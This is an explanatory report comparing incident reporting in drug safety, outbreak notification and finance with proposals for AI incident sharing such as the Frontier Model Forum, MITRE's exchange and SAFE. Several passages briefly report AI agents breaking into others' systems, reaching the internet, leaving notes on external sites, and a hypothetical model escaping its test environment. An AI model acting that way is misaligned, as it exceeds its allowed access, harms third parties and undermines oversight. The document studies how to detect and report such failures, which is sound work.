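In the United States, drug manufacturers must report suspected harm from their products to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. According to Gailmard and colleagues, doctors who report voluntarily are shielded from civil liability. For vaccines, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helps run both a passive system, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports, and an active one, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses the electronic records of large healthcare organisations. If VAERS reports suggest that a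 vaccine may be causing an illness, analysts can use the Datalink to check whether the illness is more common among vaccinated people.

### When countries must warn each other

Governments share warnings about outbreaks under the *International Health Regulations (2005)* of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. WHO counted 196 states as parties in *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, reports that the United States formally rejected the latest amendments, which took effect in September 2025.

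Four diseases are so alarming that a country must always report them: smallpox, polio, SARS and human influenza caused by a new subtype. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

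If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. National authorities should assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so WHO should hear within three days of the authorities receiving a report. In Britain, the health department has to approve the notice within the same 24 hours, according to the UK government's guidance *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025).

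An event can meet this test before many people are ill. An unusual infection that is likely to cross a border meets it on the second and third questions alone, and the answer to the first can be yes even when there are few or no human cases. Most AI reporting laws apply only after harm has occurred, but a similar test for AI might have covered the messages that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki, which were unusual and crossed a border.

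Under the regulations, officials who don't know enough to answer the questions should still keep WHO informed and consult it.

WHO can use unofficial reports, including news stories, without waiting for governments. When it asks the country concerned to verify them, the country must send an initial reply and whatever information is available within 24 hours. On December 30, 2019, ProMED, an email service that circulates news of outbreaks, carried reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. WHO asked China for information on January 1 and received it on January 3, after the deadline. WHO has no power to fine a country for replying late.

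### How 100 cases become six reports

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and it seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people. Very few of them might report it. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for harm from drugs and then checked how much of it had reached official reporting systems. Across the studies, a median of 94% had not been reported. If harm from the chatbot were reported at the same rate, the 100 cases would produce six reports.

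Those six people might report through five separate channels: the developer's feedback button, the help desk of the company that built the app, a regulator, a journalist and a public database. If the reports were spread evenly, one channel would receive two and the others one each, so nobody would see a cluster. Even if each person chose a channel at random, there would be about a 52% chance that no channel received more than two. Somebody who had all six reports could read them together and notice what they had in common.

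The 6% is only a rough guide. For the middle half of the estimates that Hazell and Shakir collected, between 82% and 98% of cases went unreported, which would mean two to 18 reports about the chatbot. Serious cases aren't reliably reported either. In the hospital studies of more serious reactions, the median unreported share was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening drug reaction in which the skin peels away. The review reports that only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national monitoring programme.

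Nobody has measured the equivalent rate for AI. It could be higher, because a feedback button is easier to find than a government form. It could be lower, because a patient often has a doctor who may suspect the drug, whereas a chatbot user has to make the connection alone. Patients who suspect a drug often don't know they can report it or are confused about how, according to a review of 21 studies described in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*.

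Gailmard and colleagues propose sending AI reports through existing channels where possible. The FDA would receive reports of medical AI failures, and the aviation reporting system would receive those involving aircraft, so each report would reach people who understand the setting. But if the same model made the same kind of mistake in a hospital and a bank, the reports would go to different agencies. Gailmard and colleagues therefore want agencies to cross-reference their reports, which matters most when each agency has only one or two reports of a problem.

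### The proportional reporting ratio

Once reports are in one place, analysts need a way to decide which deserve attention. A raw count isn't enough, because a popular drug attracts more reports of every kind. The proportional reporting ratio accounts for this by dividing the share of reports about one product that mention a particular harm by the same share for all other products in the database.

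Suppose that a shared database contains 10,000 complaints about chatbots:

| | Self-harm | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 8,940 | 9,000 |

Self-harm accounts for 30 of the 1,000 reports about Chatbot A, or 3%, and 60 of the 9,000 reports about the other chatbots, or about 0.67%. The ratio of these percentages is 4.5. The developer of Chatbot A couldn't have calculated this from its own complaints, because it would have had only the reports about Chatbot A.

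Evans, Waller and Davis developed the method with British drug reports in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001). They required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers depart from those expected if the product and the harm were unrelated. It is about 55 for Chatbot A. The formula in the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006) gives the ratio a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 6.9. Both results make chance a poor explanation for the difference.

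It would still be wrong to conclude that Chatbot A causes self-harm. The ratio compares reports with other reports, and the number of people who used each chatbot doesn't appear in it. There are several ways to get a high ratio from a harmless product:

- A newspaper story about Chatbot A and self-harm prompts readers to send in old cases.
- Chatbot A is a companion app that attracts lonely or depressed people, who were already at higher risk.
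- Several people report the same case, and nobody removes the duplicates.
- The developer fixes a billing fault, so other complaints about Chatbot A fall from 970 to 470. Self-harm is now 6% of its total and the ratio doubles to 9, although no more people have been hurt.

A dangerous product can also have a low ratio when other products attract many reports of the same harm, an effect drug regulators call masking. If a rival chatbot attracted another 300 reports of self-harm, the share for "all other chatbots" would rise to 3.9% and Chatbot A's ratio would fall to about 0.8, even though its own 30 cases would be just as worrying as before.

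Finding patterns in reports also depends on honest labels. *Why are there deadly drugs?* mentions documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported. An AI developer could similarly make a pattern harder to detect by filing self-harm cases under "user dissatisfaction".

Evans and colleagues applied their thresholds to 15 new drugs and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, and 13% were probably due to the illness the patient was taking the drug for. The other 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further investigation. The method is therefore a reasonable way to choose what to investigate first. The high share of known side effects suggests that it can detect real ones, though it doesn't show how many were missed.

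### The rotavirus vaccine and Vioxx

Passive reports work much better for some harms than for others. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of vaccinated babies with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside another and blocks it. Twelve of the babies developed symptoms within a week of a dose. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies confirmed the link and put the risk at roughly one in 10,000.

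Fifteen reports were enough because the condition is rare and easy to recognise, and it appeared soon after vaccination. Officials also knew to look for it. Five cases had occurred among about 10,000 vaccinated babies in trials before approval, compared with one among about 4,600 others. That difference was too small to prove anything, but the vaccine's label mentioned it.

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold mainly for arthritis, stayed on the market for more than five years. It increased the risk of heart attacks, which are already common among older people. If one in 100 older patients has a heart attack each year, a drug that raises the risk by half would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year among a million of them. But a doctor with 20 such patients on the drug would see about one heart attack every three years instead of one every five, and would have little reason to blame the painkiller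 or report the heart attack.

Researchers had to compare people who took Vioxx with people who didn't. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, but Merck argued that the older drug had protected the heart. In 2004 a study of medical records from Kaiser Permanente in California also found an increased risk. Merck withdrew Vioxx that September, after another trial found an increased risk compared with a placebo, which could not have protected the heart.

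Some AI failures resemble the vaccine's side effect. If an agent deletes a user's entire drive, the damage is unusual, it follows immediately, and the user can usually see what caused it. A few reports about the same product should be enough to start an investigation. Users spotted the flattering version of GPT-4o for similar reasons.

Other possible harms are more like the heart attacks. Teenagers become depressed, adults develop delusions and banks refuse loans without AI too. A chatbot that made depression 10% more common among its users could affect a very large number of people without producing any case that looked unusual. Reports would be a poor way to find this harm. OpenAI's weekly estimate of users with mental health risk factors would be too, because it has no comparison group.

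Sidhu and colleagues argue that developers and deployers may be unable to detect diffuse harms, and that detection then relies entirely on reports from the people affected. They are right about the limits of company logs, but the Vioxx case suggests that reports can also miss a harm when it is common for other reasons. To detect such a harm, somebody has to compare users with similar people who don't use the product, or compare the same people before and after a change.

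Developers could do part of this by releasing an update to a random half of users first, but they would still see only what happened in their own products. Developers know who used a chatbot and hospitals know who became ill, but neither normally knows both. Linking their records would require strong privacy protection because both kinds are highly sensitive.

Medical records also have gaps. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British hospital statistics with voluntary reports for 20 types of drug reaction. Depending on the reaction, the number of reports ranged from none to 130% of the number in the hospital data. A figure above 100% means the voluntary system included cases the hospital statistics missed, so an agency that relied on either source alone would miss some cases.

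### Testing for harm to particular groups

An AI system can work well for most people and badly for a few. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) designed a statistical test to detect this from complaints about a single system as they arrive. The test checks whether any group, such as women over 65, makes up a larger share of the complaints than of the system's users.

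Analysts also have to allow for some groups complaining more readily than others. Suppose that no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of reports for the same amount of harm. If a group is overrepresented in the reports by a factor of 1.75, its true rate of harm must be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4 times the average.

An analyst who runs an ordinary significance test after every new complaint will probably get a false alarm eventually, because each test adds to the risk of one. A sequential test limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the analyst checks the data.

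Dai and colleagues prefer a version that works like a bet. For each group, the analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the next complaint will come from that group. The odds are set so that the bet makes no money on average unless the group is overrepresented by more than the chosen factor. A large profit is therefore evidence that the group is overrepresented by more than that factor.

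For example, suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and the analyst wants an alarm only if the group sends more than 20% of complaints, twice its share. With one possible size of bet, each complaint from the group multiplies the analyst's money by 1.8, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends exactly 20% of complaints, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the analyst gains nothing on average.

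An analyst who is watching 29 groups and accepts a 10% risk of any false alarm waits until the $1 has grown to $290 before raising an alarm. A bet that makes no profit on average has at most a one in 290 chance of ever reaching that sum, and across 29 groups those chances add up to at most 10%. If the group were sending 40% of the complaints, the money would typically reach $290 after about 56 complaints. The real test adjusts the size of the bet as complaints come in.

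The method relies on three main assumptions:

- The analyst knows what share of all users belongs to each group.
- Complaints arrive independently, and the mix of people complaining stays the same over time. Dai and colleagues say that this one can be relaxed.
- The analyst can put a sensible limit on how much more readily one group complains than another.

An online campaign encouraging members of one group to complain would violate the second and third assumptions.

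Dai and colleagues first tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They ran it on the reports in the order they arrived and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on May 8. Later research confirmed that young men were at the highest risk. However, the researchers had the advantage of hindsight because they already knew which illness to look for. They suggest that officials could have learned to look for myocarditis from case studies published in early 2021.

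Their second case used real American mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated complaints. They tested 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age, for unusually frequent refusals of applicants with low debts relative to their income. When financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the betting version needed an average of 638 complaints to raise its first alarm. On average, the group it flagged was refused in this way 1.7 times as often as applicants in general. When the least healthy applicants complained most, the alarm came sooner, after 403 complaints, and the flagged group's true risk was slightly lower.

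Those results used the lowest threshold, an overrepresentation of 1.2. Raising it to 1.8 to guard against uneven reporting increased the first figure from 638 complaints to more than 16,000. If only 6% of refused applicants complained, it would take about 10,600 refusals to collect even 638 complaints.

Dai and colleagues didn't test the method on real complaints about an AI system. The method seems best suited to systems like the one that reads payslips for housing benefit, because the city knows who applied. A chatbot's developer may not know its users' age or sex, and outsiders know even less. The test compares groups, so it might never flag a system that harmed everyone equally.

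### Seven days, one day, seven days

Counting outbreaks doesn't show how quickly a country finds them. In 2021 Frieden, Lee and colleagues, in *7-1-7*, proposed measuring the speed of detection and response in every outbreak. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* sets out the target:

- Detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence.
- Notify the responsible public health authority within one day of detection.
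- Complete the early response, such as starting an investigation, within seven days of notification.

Earlier measures of preparedness mostly recorded whether a country had capacities such as a laboratory or a surveillance system, but a country can have both and still react slowly to an outbreak. Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* adds that time limits suit infectious diseases because cases grow exponentially, so each day of delay leads to many more cases. Some AI failures, such as a self-copying worm, also grow this way, but a faulty benefits system usually does harm at a steadier rate.

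Two early studies found that countries often missed the 7-1-7 target. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (2022) covers Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, and *Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda* covers only Uganda.

| Study | Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | Met all three |
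|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | – |
| Uganda, 2021–2022 | 42 | 52% | 74% | 45% | 24% |

In both studies notification was the most reliable step. Once somebody had recognised an outbreak, they usually told the authorities within a day.

The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) summarises newer research on 1,680 outbreaks, of which 1,415 were in Thailand. None of the outbreaks in Thai hotels met the full target. The most widespread cause of delay across the research was that patients waited before seeking care. Familiarity with the hazard helped. In Zambia, 60% of cholera outbreaks met the full target, compared with 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards. If AI failures follow the same pattern, investigators will probably be slowest with new kinds of failure.

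The target is also meant to help officials find what went wrong, so after each outbreak they record the bottlenecks that delayed them. In *From 18 countries to yours*, the Alliance counts 505 bottlenecks across 148 events, 45% of them in the early response. Uganda used its findings in its national health security plan for 2023, where 17% of the 108 detailed activities matched recommendations from its 7-1-7 reviews.

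The Alliance concludes that countries that study their own responses get better at them. This is plausible, but the Alliance exists to promote the target. A comparison with similar countries that don't use the target would be stronger evidence. The percentages also leave out outbreaks that nobody detected.

None of the six AI incidents of 2026 with usable dates would have met a seven-day limit for detection. The attack on Hugging Face came closest, at nine days. The 7-1-7 clock starts when an outbreak emerges, even if officials can only work out that date later, so a country that is slow to notice an outbreak gets a worse result. California's deadline for AI developers starts at discovery, so a developer that is slow to notice an incident can still meet it.

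## Sharing warnings between competitors, as finance does

A bank that admits a failure may lose customers to the banks it has warned, whereas doctors rarely lose patients by reporting a case of measles. AI developers have the same problem as banks. Financial regulators have spent decades getting competing firms to disclose problems, partly because some dangers are not visible to any single firm.

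### What each bank knew about Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of the American trader Bill Hwang. It placed most of its bets through total return swaps. In these contracts, a bank buys shares and passes the gains or losses on to its client, who pays a fee and puts down money as security. The bank owns the shares, so the client's name doesn't appear in public lists of large shareholders.

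By March 2021 the investment firm Archegos had positions worth about $160 billion, built on about $36 billion of its own money, according to US prosecutors. It had spread them across several banks, and many were in the same few companies. Each bank knew how much it had financed but not how much its rivals had. Archegos misled banks that asked, and a jury convicted its founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud in 2024.

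Suppose six banks each hold $10 billion of shares in one company for the same client, who has put down $2 billion at each bank. Each bank calculates that the client's money covers a 20% fall in the price, and that selling its own $10 billion of shares would push the price down by less than that. But in a crisis all six banks would sell at once, and selling $60 billion of shares would push the price down by more than 20%.

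Competitors have little reason to start cooperating during a crisis if they haven't arranged to do so beforehand. In late March 2021, the share price of ViacomCBS, one of Archegos's largest holdings, fell sharply, and Archegos couldn't pay what it owed. Its banks discussed selling the shares slowly, but the first to sell would get the best price, and some sold without waiting. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura nearly $3 billion.

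American regulators could not see the whole position either, because their rule requiring firms to report this type of swap to a central database did not take effect until that November. The EU's markets regulator later used European derivatives reports to trace how the positions had grown, so officials had some of the evidence before the collapse.

AI developers have a similar blind spot when someone splits a task between several companies' models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that a person can combine models to do harmful work that none of them would do alone. Each developer's logs may contain only a harmless-looking part of the work. Irregular's faulty tests were another example, because only Irregular could see that several developers had the same problem.

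### How finance pools its evidence

| System | What firms supply | Who receives it | Deadline | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports (US) | Transactions that a bank suspects involve crime | FinCEN, part of the US Treasury | 30 days after detection, or 60 if there is no known suspect | A database that investigators search |
| Computer-incident notices (US) | Notice of an incident that seriously disrupts a bank or is likely to | The bank's main federal supervisor | 36 hours after the bank determines that the incident qualifies | Help for the bank, and warnings to others if needed |
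| Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (EU) | Reports on major computer incidents | The national supervisor, which informs EU authorities | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it; updates after 72 hours and a month | Follow-up by supervisors; a yearly anonymised summary |
| Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, or FIRE (international) | About 100 standard data fields, roughly half of them optional | Any authority that adopts the format | Set by that authority | Reports that different authorities can compare |
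| FS-ISAC, the industry's threat-sharing centre | Attacks and threats that members notice | The centre and its other members | None | Alerts, which can leave out the sender's name |
| Stress tests (US) | Details of banks' loans and trading positions | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank | Yearly | Estimated losses in an imagined crisis, which help set how much capital banks need |

The American 36-hour rule also covers suppliers. A company that provides computer services to banks must tell the affected banks as soon as possible if an incident disrupts those services for four hours or more. A similar rule could cover AI testing companies such as Irregular.

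DORA balances speed and accuracy by requiring three reports. The first contains basic facts, which the firm can correct in the second, and the third explains the cause. Anthropic's first account of its break-ins, in July 2026, needed that kind of correction.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in 2025 because a bank operating in several countries might have to describe one incident in several incompatible ways. The format does not require anyone to report, but it could still be useful for AI, where a developer may soon have to report the same event to the EU, California and New York.

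Regulators use stress tests to look for trouble before there is anything to report. In 2024 the Federal Reserve estimated that the biggest banks would lose $70 billion to $85 billion if five large hedge funds failed at the same time in a market shock. The Bank of England ran a broader exercise with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers and hedge funds. It asked each firm how it would react to a crisis and then compared the answers. The comparison showed that some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, a problem that wasn't apparent from any single firm's plan.

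### When banks cry wolf

Suspicious activity reports show how a reporting system can fail by producing too many reports. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modelled a bank that monitors transactions and decides which ones to report. The government investigates some of the reports and fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. The bank cannot fully convey how suspicious a transaction looks, so investigators mainly learn whether the bank reported it.

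Suppose filing a report costs a bank $100, and an unreported laundering case has a 10% chance of being discovered. The bank will file whenever the expected fine for not filing (the probability of laundering × 10% × the fine) exceeds $100. It handles 1,000 transactions that each have a 10% chance of being laundering, and 100,000 that each have a 0.1% chance. Investigators have time to check 500 reports.

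| | Fine of $50,000 | Fine of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bank reports if the chance of laundering is above | 2% | 0.02% |
| Reports filed | 1,000 | 101,000 |
| Real cases among them | 100 | 200 |
| Real cases found in 500 reports picked at random | 50 | About 1 |

The higher fine doubles the number of real cases in the files but nearly eliminates the investigators' chance of finding them. A fine that is too low also fails, because the bank then saves money by neither monitoring nor reporting. Takáts suggested reducing fines and charging banks a small fee for each report, to give them a reason to leave out the weakest ones.

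The American figures are consistent with this. Banks filed about 204,000 suspicious activity reports in 2001 and 523,000 in 2005, as penalties increased, but prosecutions for money laundering did not rise to match. In the 2024 financial year, financial firms of all kinds filed 4.7 million. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports in 2017. At the median bank that tracked follow-up, law enforcement pursued about 4% of reports.

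These numbers are not proof that banks file needless reports, because fraud has grown and banks' software has become better at finding it. Investigators can also use a report without contacting the bank that sent it. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency say that more than four in five of the cases they recommend for prosecution involve someone named in some kind of bank filing. A report that nobody reads this year may help convict someone in five years, but it is much less useful as an early warning.

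Regulators have tried to limit the volume of reports. They narrowed the 36-hour rule before adopting it, after banks objected, and expected only about 150 notices a year. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank supervisors reminded banks that they don't have to document every decision not to file a suspicious activity report.

An AI regulator could tell reports apart more easily than Takáts's investigators, because a developer can attach the transcript of an incident and AI models can sort thousands of transcripts by severity in a day. This weakens the assumption that every report looks the same. But the regulator would need access to the transcripts, which developers guard closely, and would have to check that its models were not discarding the important ones.

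### What AI developers tell each other

The closest thing AI has to FS-ISAC is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large developers set up in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share three types of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, including the ability to act autonomously. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their tests or monitors.

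In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gave the first account of the results. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could be used for either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum did not say how many warnings members had exchanged or how quickly anyone had acted on them. The agreement's full text is not public, and the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that outsiders cannot tell whether or how it will be enforced.

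The summer of 2026 was an obvious test of the Forum, because four of its six members had agents involved in that year's incidents. If OpenAI had privately warned the others in late May, when one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet, Anthropic would have had a reason to search its logs about eight weeks earlier than it did. Members may have exchanged warnings that they have not disclosed. But the Forum can only pass on a danger that a member has recognised, and in late May OpenAI had not yet understood the signs. Hugging Face and Irregular, which held other important evidence, were not members.

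Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns, as in the crying-wolf argument, that broad legal definitions would produce so many reports that regulators would miss the serious ones. It proposes leaving most near misses to voluntary sharing. It also argues that sharing something in confidence should not trigger a legal duty to report it, because companies would share less if it did. Deadlines, it adds, should leave time for proper analysis.

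Companies that would have to obey broader rules have an interest in narrow ones, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The objection to short deadlines is weaker than it looks, because DORA doesn't require a finished analysis in the first report. The point about confidential sharing is sound as long as telling five competitors about a break-in doesn't satisfy an existing duty to tell the government. It shouldn't create a new duty to do so.

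### The government's plans and MITRE's exchange

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. A year later the administration said it would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). It is not clear whether this group is the AI-ISAC under another name. There is no public evidence yet that either has passed on warnings.

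In November the White House's AI task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). CISA, the agency that normally works with those industries on security, is not part of the task force, and experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the group could struggle without it.

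In October 2024 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened an exchange called AI Incident Sharing with more than a dozen companies and organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and FS-ISAC. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing it to participants. MITRE also maintains a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, illustrated with dozens of case studies of real attacks and demonstrations by researchers. The case studies help a company defend its own AI system, but they deal mainly with attacks on AI, whereas in most of the agent incidents of 2026 nobody had attacked the agents.

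### The SAFE proposal

On August 4, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, a coalition of more than 120 organisations proposed an exchange for that kind of failure. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to draft the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Members would report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

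- accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised

They would also report certain near misses. Under the draft quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a developer would have to report a break-in even if its model had mistaken a real target for a simulated one, as Anthropic's models apparently had.

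Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, they would publish the basic facts within 30 days and an update on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Under this timetable, SAFE would have heard of Gemini's break-ins by about August 6, six weeks before Google confirmed them publicly.

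Members would also preserve records of the agent's instructions, its tool use and the credentials it held. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) to an aircraft's flight recorder. SAFE would look for safeguards that had failed repeatedly and publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings that other companies could use.

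Near misses may be the most valuable incidents to share. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, but other companies running similar agents need to know about it.

SAFE has no formal safe harbour, so a member could lose a lawsuit because of its own report. The alliance expects companies to take part anyway because security teams are used to sharing information about attacks. But a developer that reports a rogue agent is describing something it did to others, unlike a bank that warns others about a hacker who attacked it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance. Without them, SAFE would receive reports mostly from companies that use AI agents or defend against them, while the Frontier Model Forum would receive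 reports from the companies that train them. The Hugging Face break-in was solved when one company of each type compared evidence by phone.

The Open Secure AI Alliance joined the Linux Foundation in September (Linux Foundation, 2026). That month, its *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a draft open for comment, so SAFE appears not to have exchanged anything yet.

### Who should hold the reports

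SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, but Accascina argues in his CircleID article that it leaves out that system's most important feature, a neutral public body to receive the reports. SAFE would consist of participating organisations, with governments only as "non-controlling observers". Its members would in effect decide what counts as an incident and which lessons the public may see.

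Accascina would keep individual reports confidential and publish the lessons by default. A company could correct errors and point out the risks of publication, but it could not decide alone whether publication was safe. He would also give public institutions such as the OECD a role in defining incidents and distributing the lessons. He warns against leaving this until later, citing ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses. In his view, ICANN took nearly 20 years to gain the international legitimacy that its founders had assumed they could add afterwards.

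When a reader asked what SAFE could offer if it depends on companies volunteering evidence, Accascina replied that a common record would be better than no system. That is probably right, since FS-ISAC has operated since 1999 without a public body in charge, and banks still find it worth paying for. However, banks must also report serious incidents to their supervisors, even if they don't share them with FS-ISAC. Companies using SAFE would have no such duty for most agent incidents, and people might wrongly take a short list of reports as a sign that little had gone wrong.

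Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they modelled it on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is also an industry body, but US law requires most brokers to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI authority without a similar overseer would lack much of what makes FINRA effective.

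### Antitrust law and secrecy

Competition law forbids rivals from coordinating prices or agreeing to restrict what they sell, and regulators are suspicious when rivals exchange commercial plans. But sharing technical warnings is usually safe. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause problems, because the details of an attack reveal little about prices. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an explicit antitrust exemption and protection from some lawsuits. The law was close to expiring in mid-November 2026.

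Some AI warnings fit these rules better than others. A jailbreak defeats a security control, much like the threats the 2015 law was written to address. But if OpenAI told Google that an unreleased model had learned to break out of its test environment, it would also reveal how capable its next product was. If both companies then agreed to delay their releases, the public might be safer, but a court could treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of competition.

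Uncertainty about what AI companies may share with each other slows their efforts to do so. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with members' lawyers and experts to define what they could share. The Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on antitrust and on export controls, which can restrict the transfer of sensitive technical information to foreigners (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also wanted agencies to explain when they might have to publish information that a company had shared with them voluntarily.

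Developers can avoid much of the legal risk by sharing less detail. For example, a developer could warn other companies to look for notes that agents have been leaving in stores of software packages, without revealing which model left them or how well it performed.

### When many firms rely on one model

Archegos's banks all depended on the same client. Many businesses now depend on the same few AI models, which creates a similar risk of correlated failure, where a single fault affects many of them at once. Suppose that 100 banks each use an AI system with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the systems fail independently, an average of one bank is affected each day, and the chance that ten or more are affected on the same day is less than one in a million. If all the banks use the same model and its faults affect them equally, each bank's risk is still 1% and the average is still one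 bank a day, but on one day in 100, on average, all 100 systems fail together.

Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, one of the companies that later drafted SAFE, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks within hours. The fault was obvious because the screens went blue, but a subtle fault in an AI model could spread just as widely without being noticed.

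Suppose 40 lenders use the same model to read payslips, and each mistakenly refuses an average of ten applicants a week. An update raises this average to 13. A single lender would see nothing unusual, because a count that averages ten often varies by three from week to week. Across all 40 lenders, mistaken refusals rise from 400 to 520 a week, and that increase is about six times the normal weekly variation in the total. A shared centre could detect the fault in the first week if each lender counted its mistakes reliably and reported the count with the model's version. The centre wouldn't need customers' names or loan prices, so the antitrust risk would be small.

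When AI failures happen matters as much as how many there are. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes a global database of AI trading failures, because firms report these confidentially to regulators and public databases miss them. Regulators would enter any AI-driven trade that moved a price by more than 5% or took trading volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average. To protect commercial secrets, the database would leave out dates and times. Gupta and colleagues tested the design on 2,999 synthetic incidents and found it could still reveal patterns. But without dates, nobody could tell from the database whether ten firms had failed in the same minute or over ten years. Recording the week of each incident would protect most secrets and keep much of the database's value as a warning.

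The simplest protection is to find out in advance which firms depend on which suppliers. Under DORA, financial firms must give supervisors a register of their technology suppliers, and EU authorities use these registers to decide which suppliers need direct oversight. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank may also unknowingly use a model that another supplier has built into its product.

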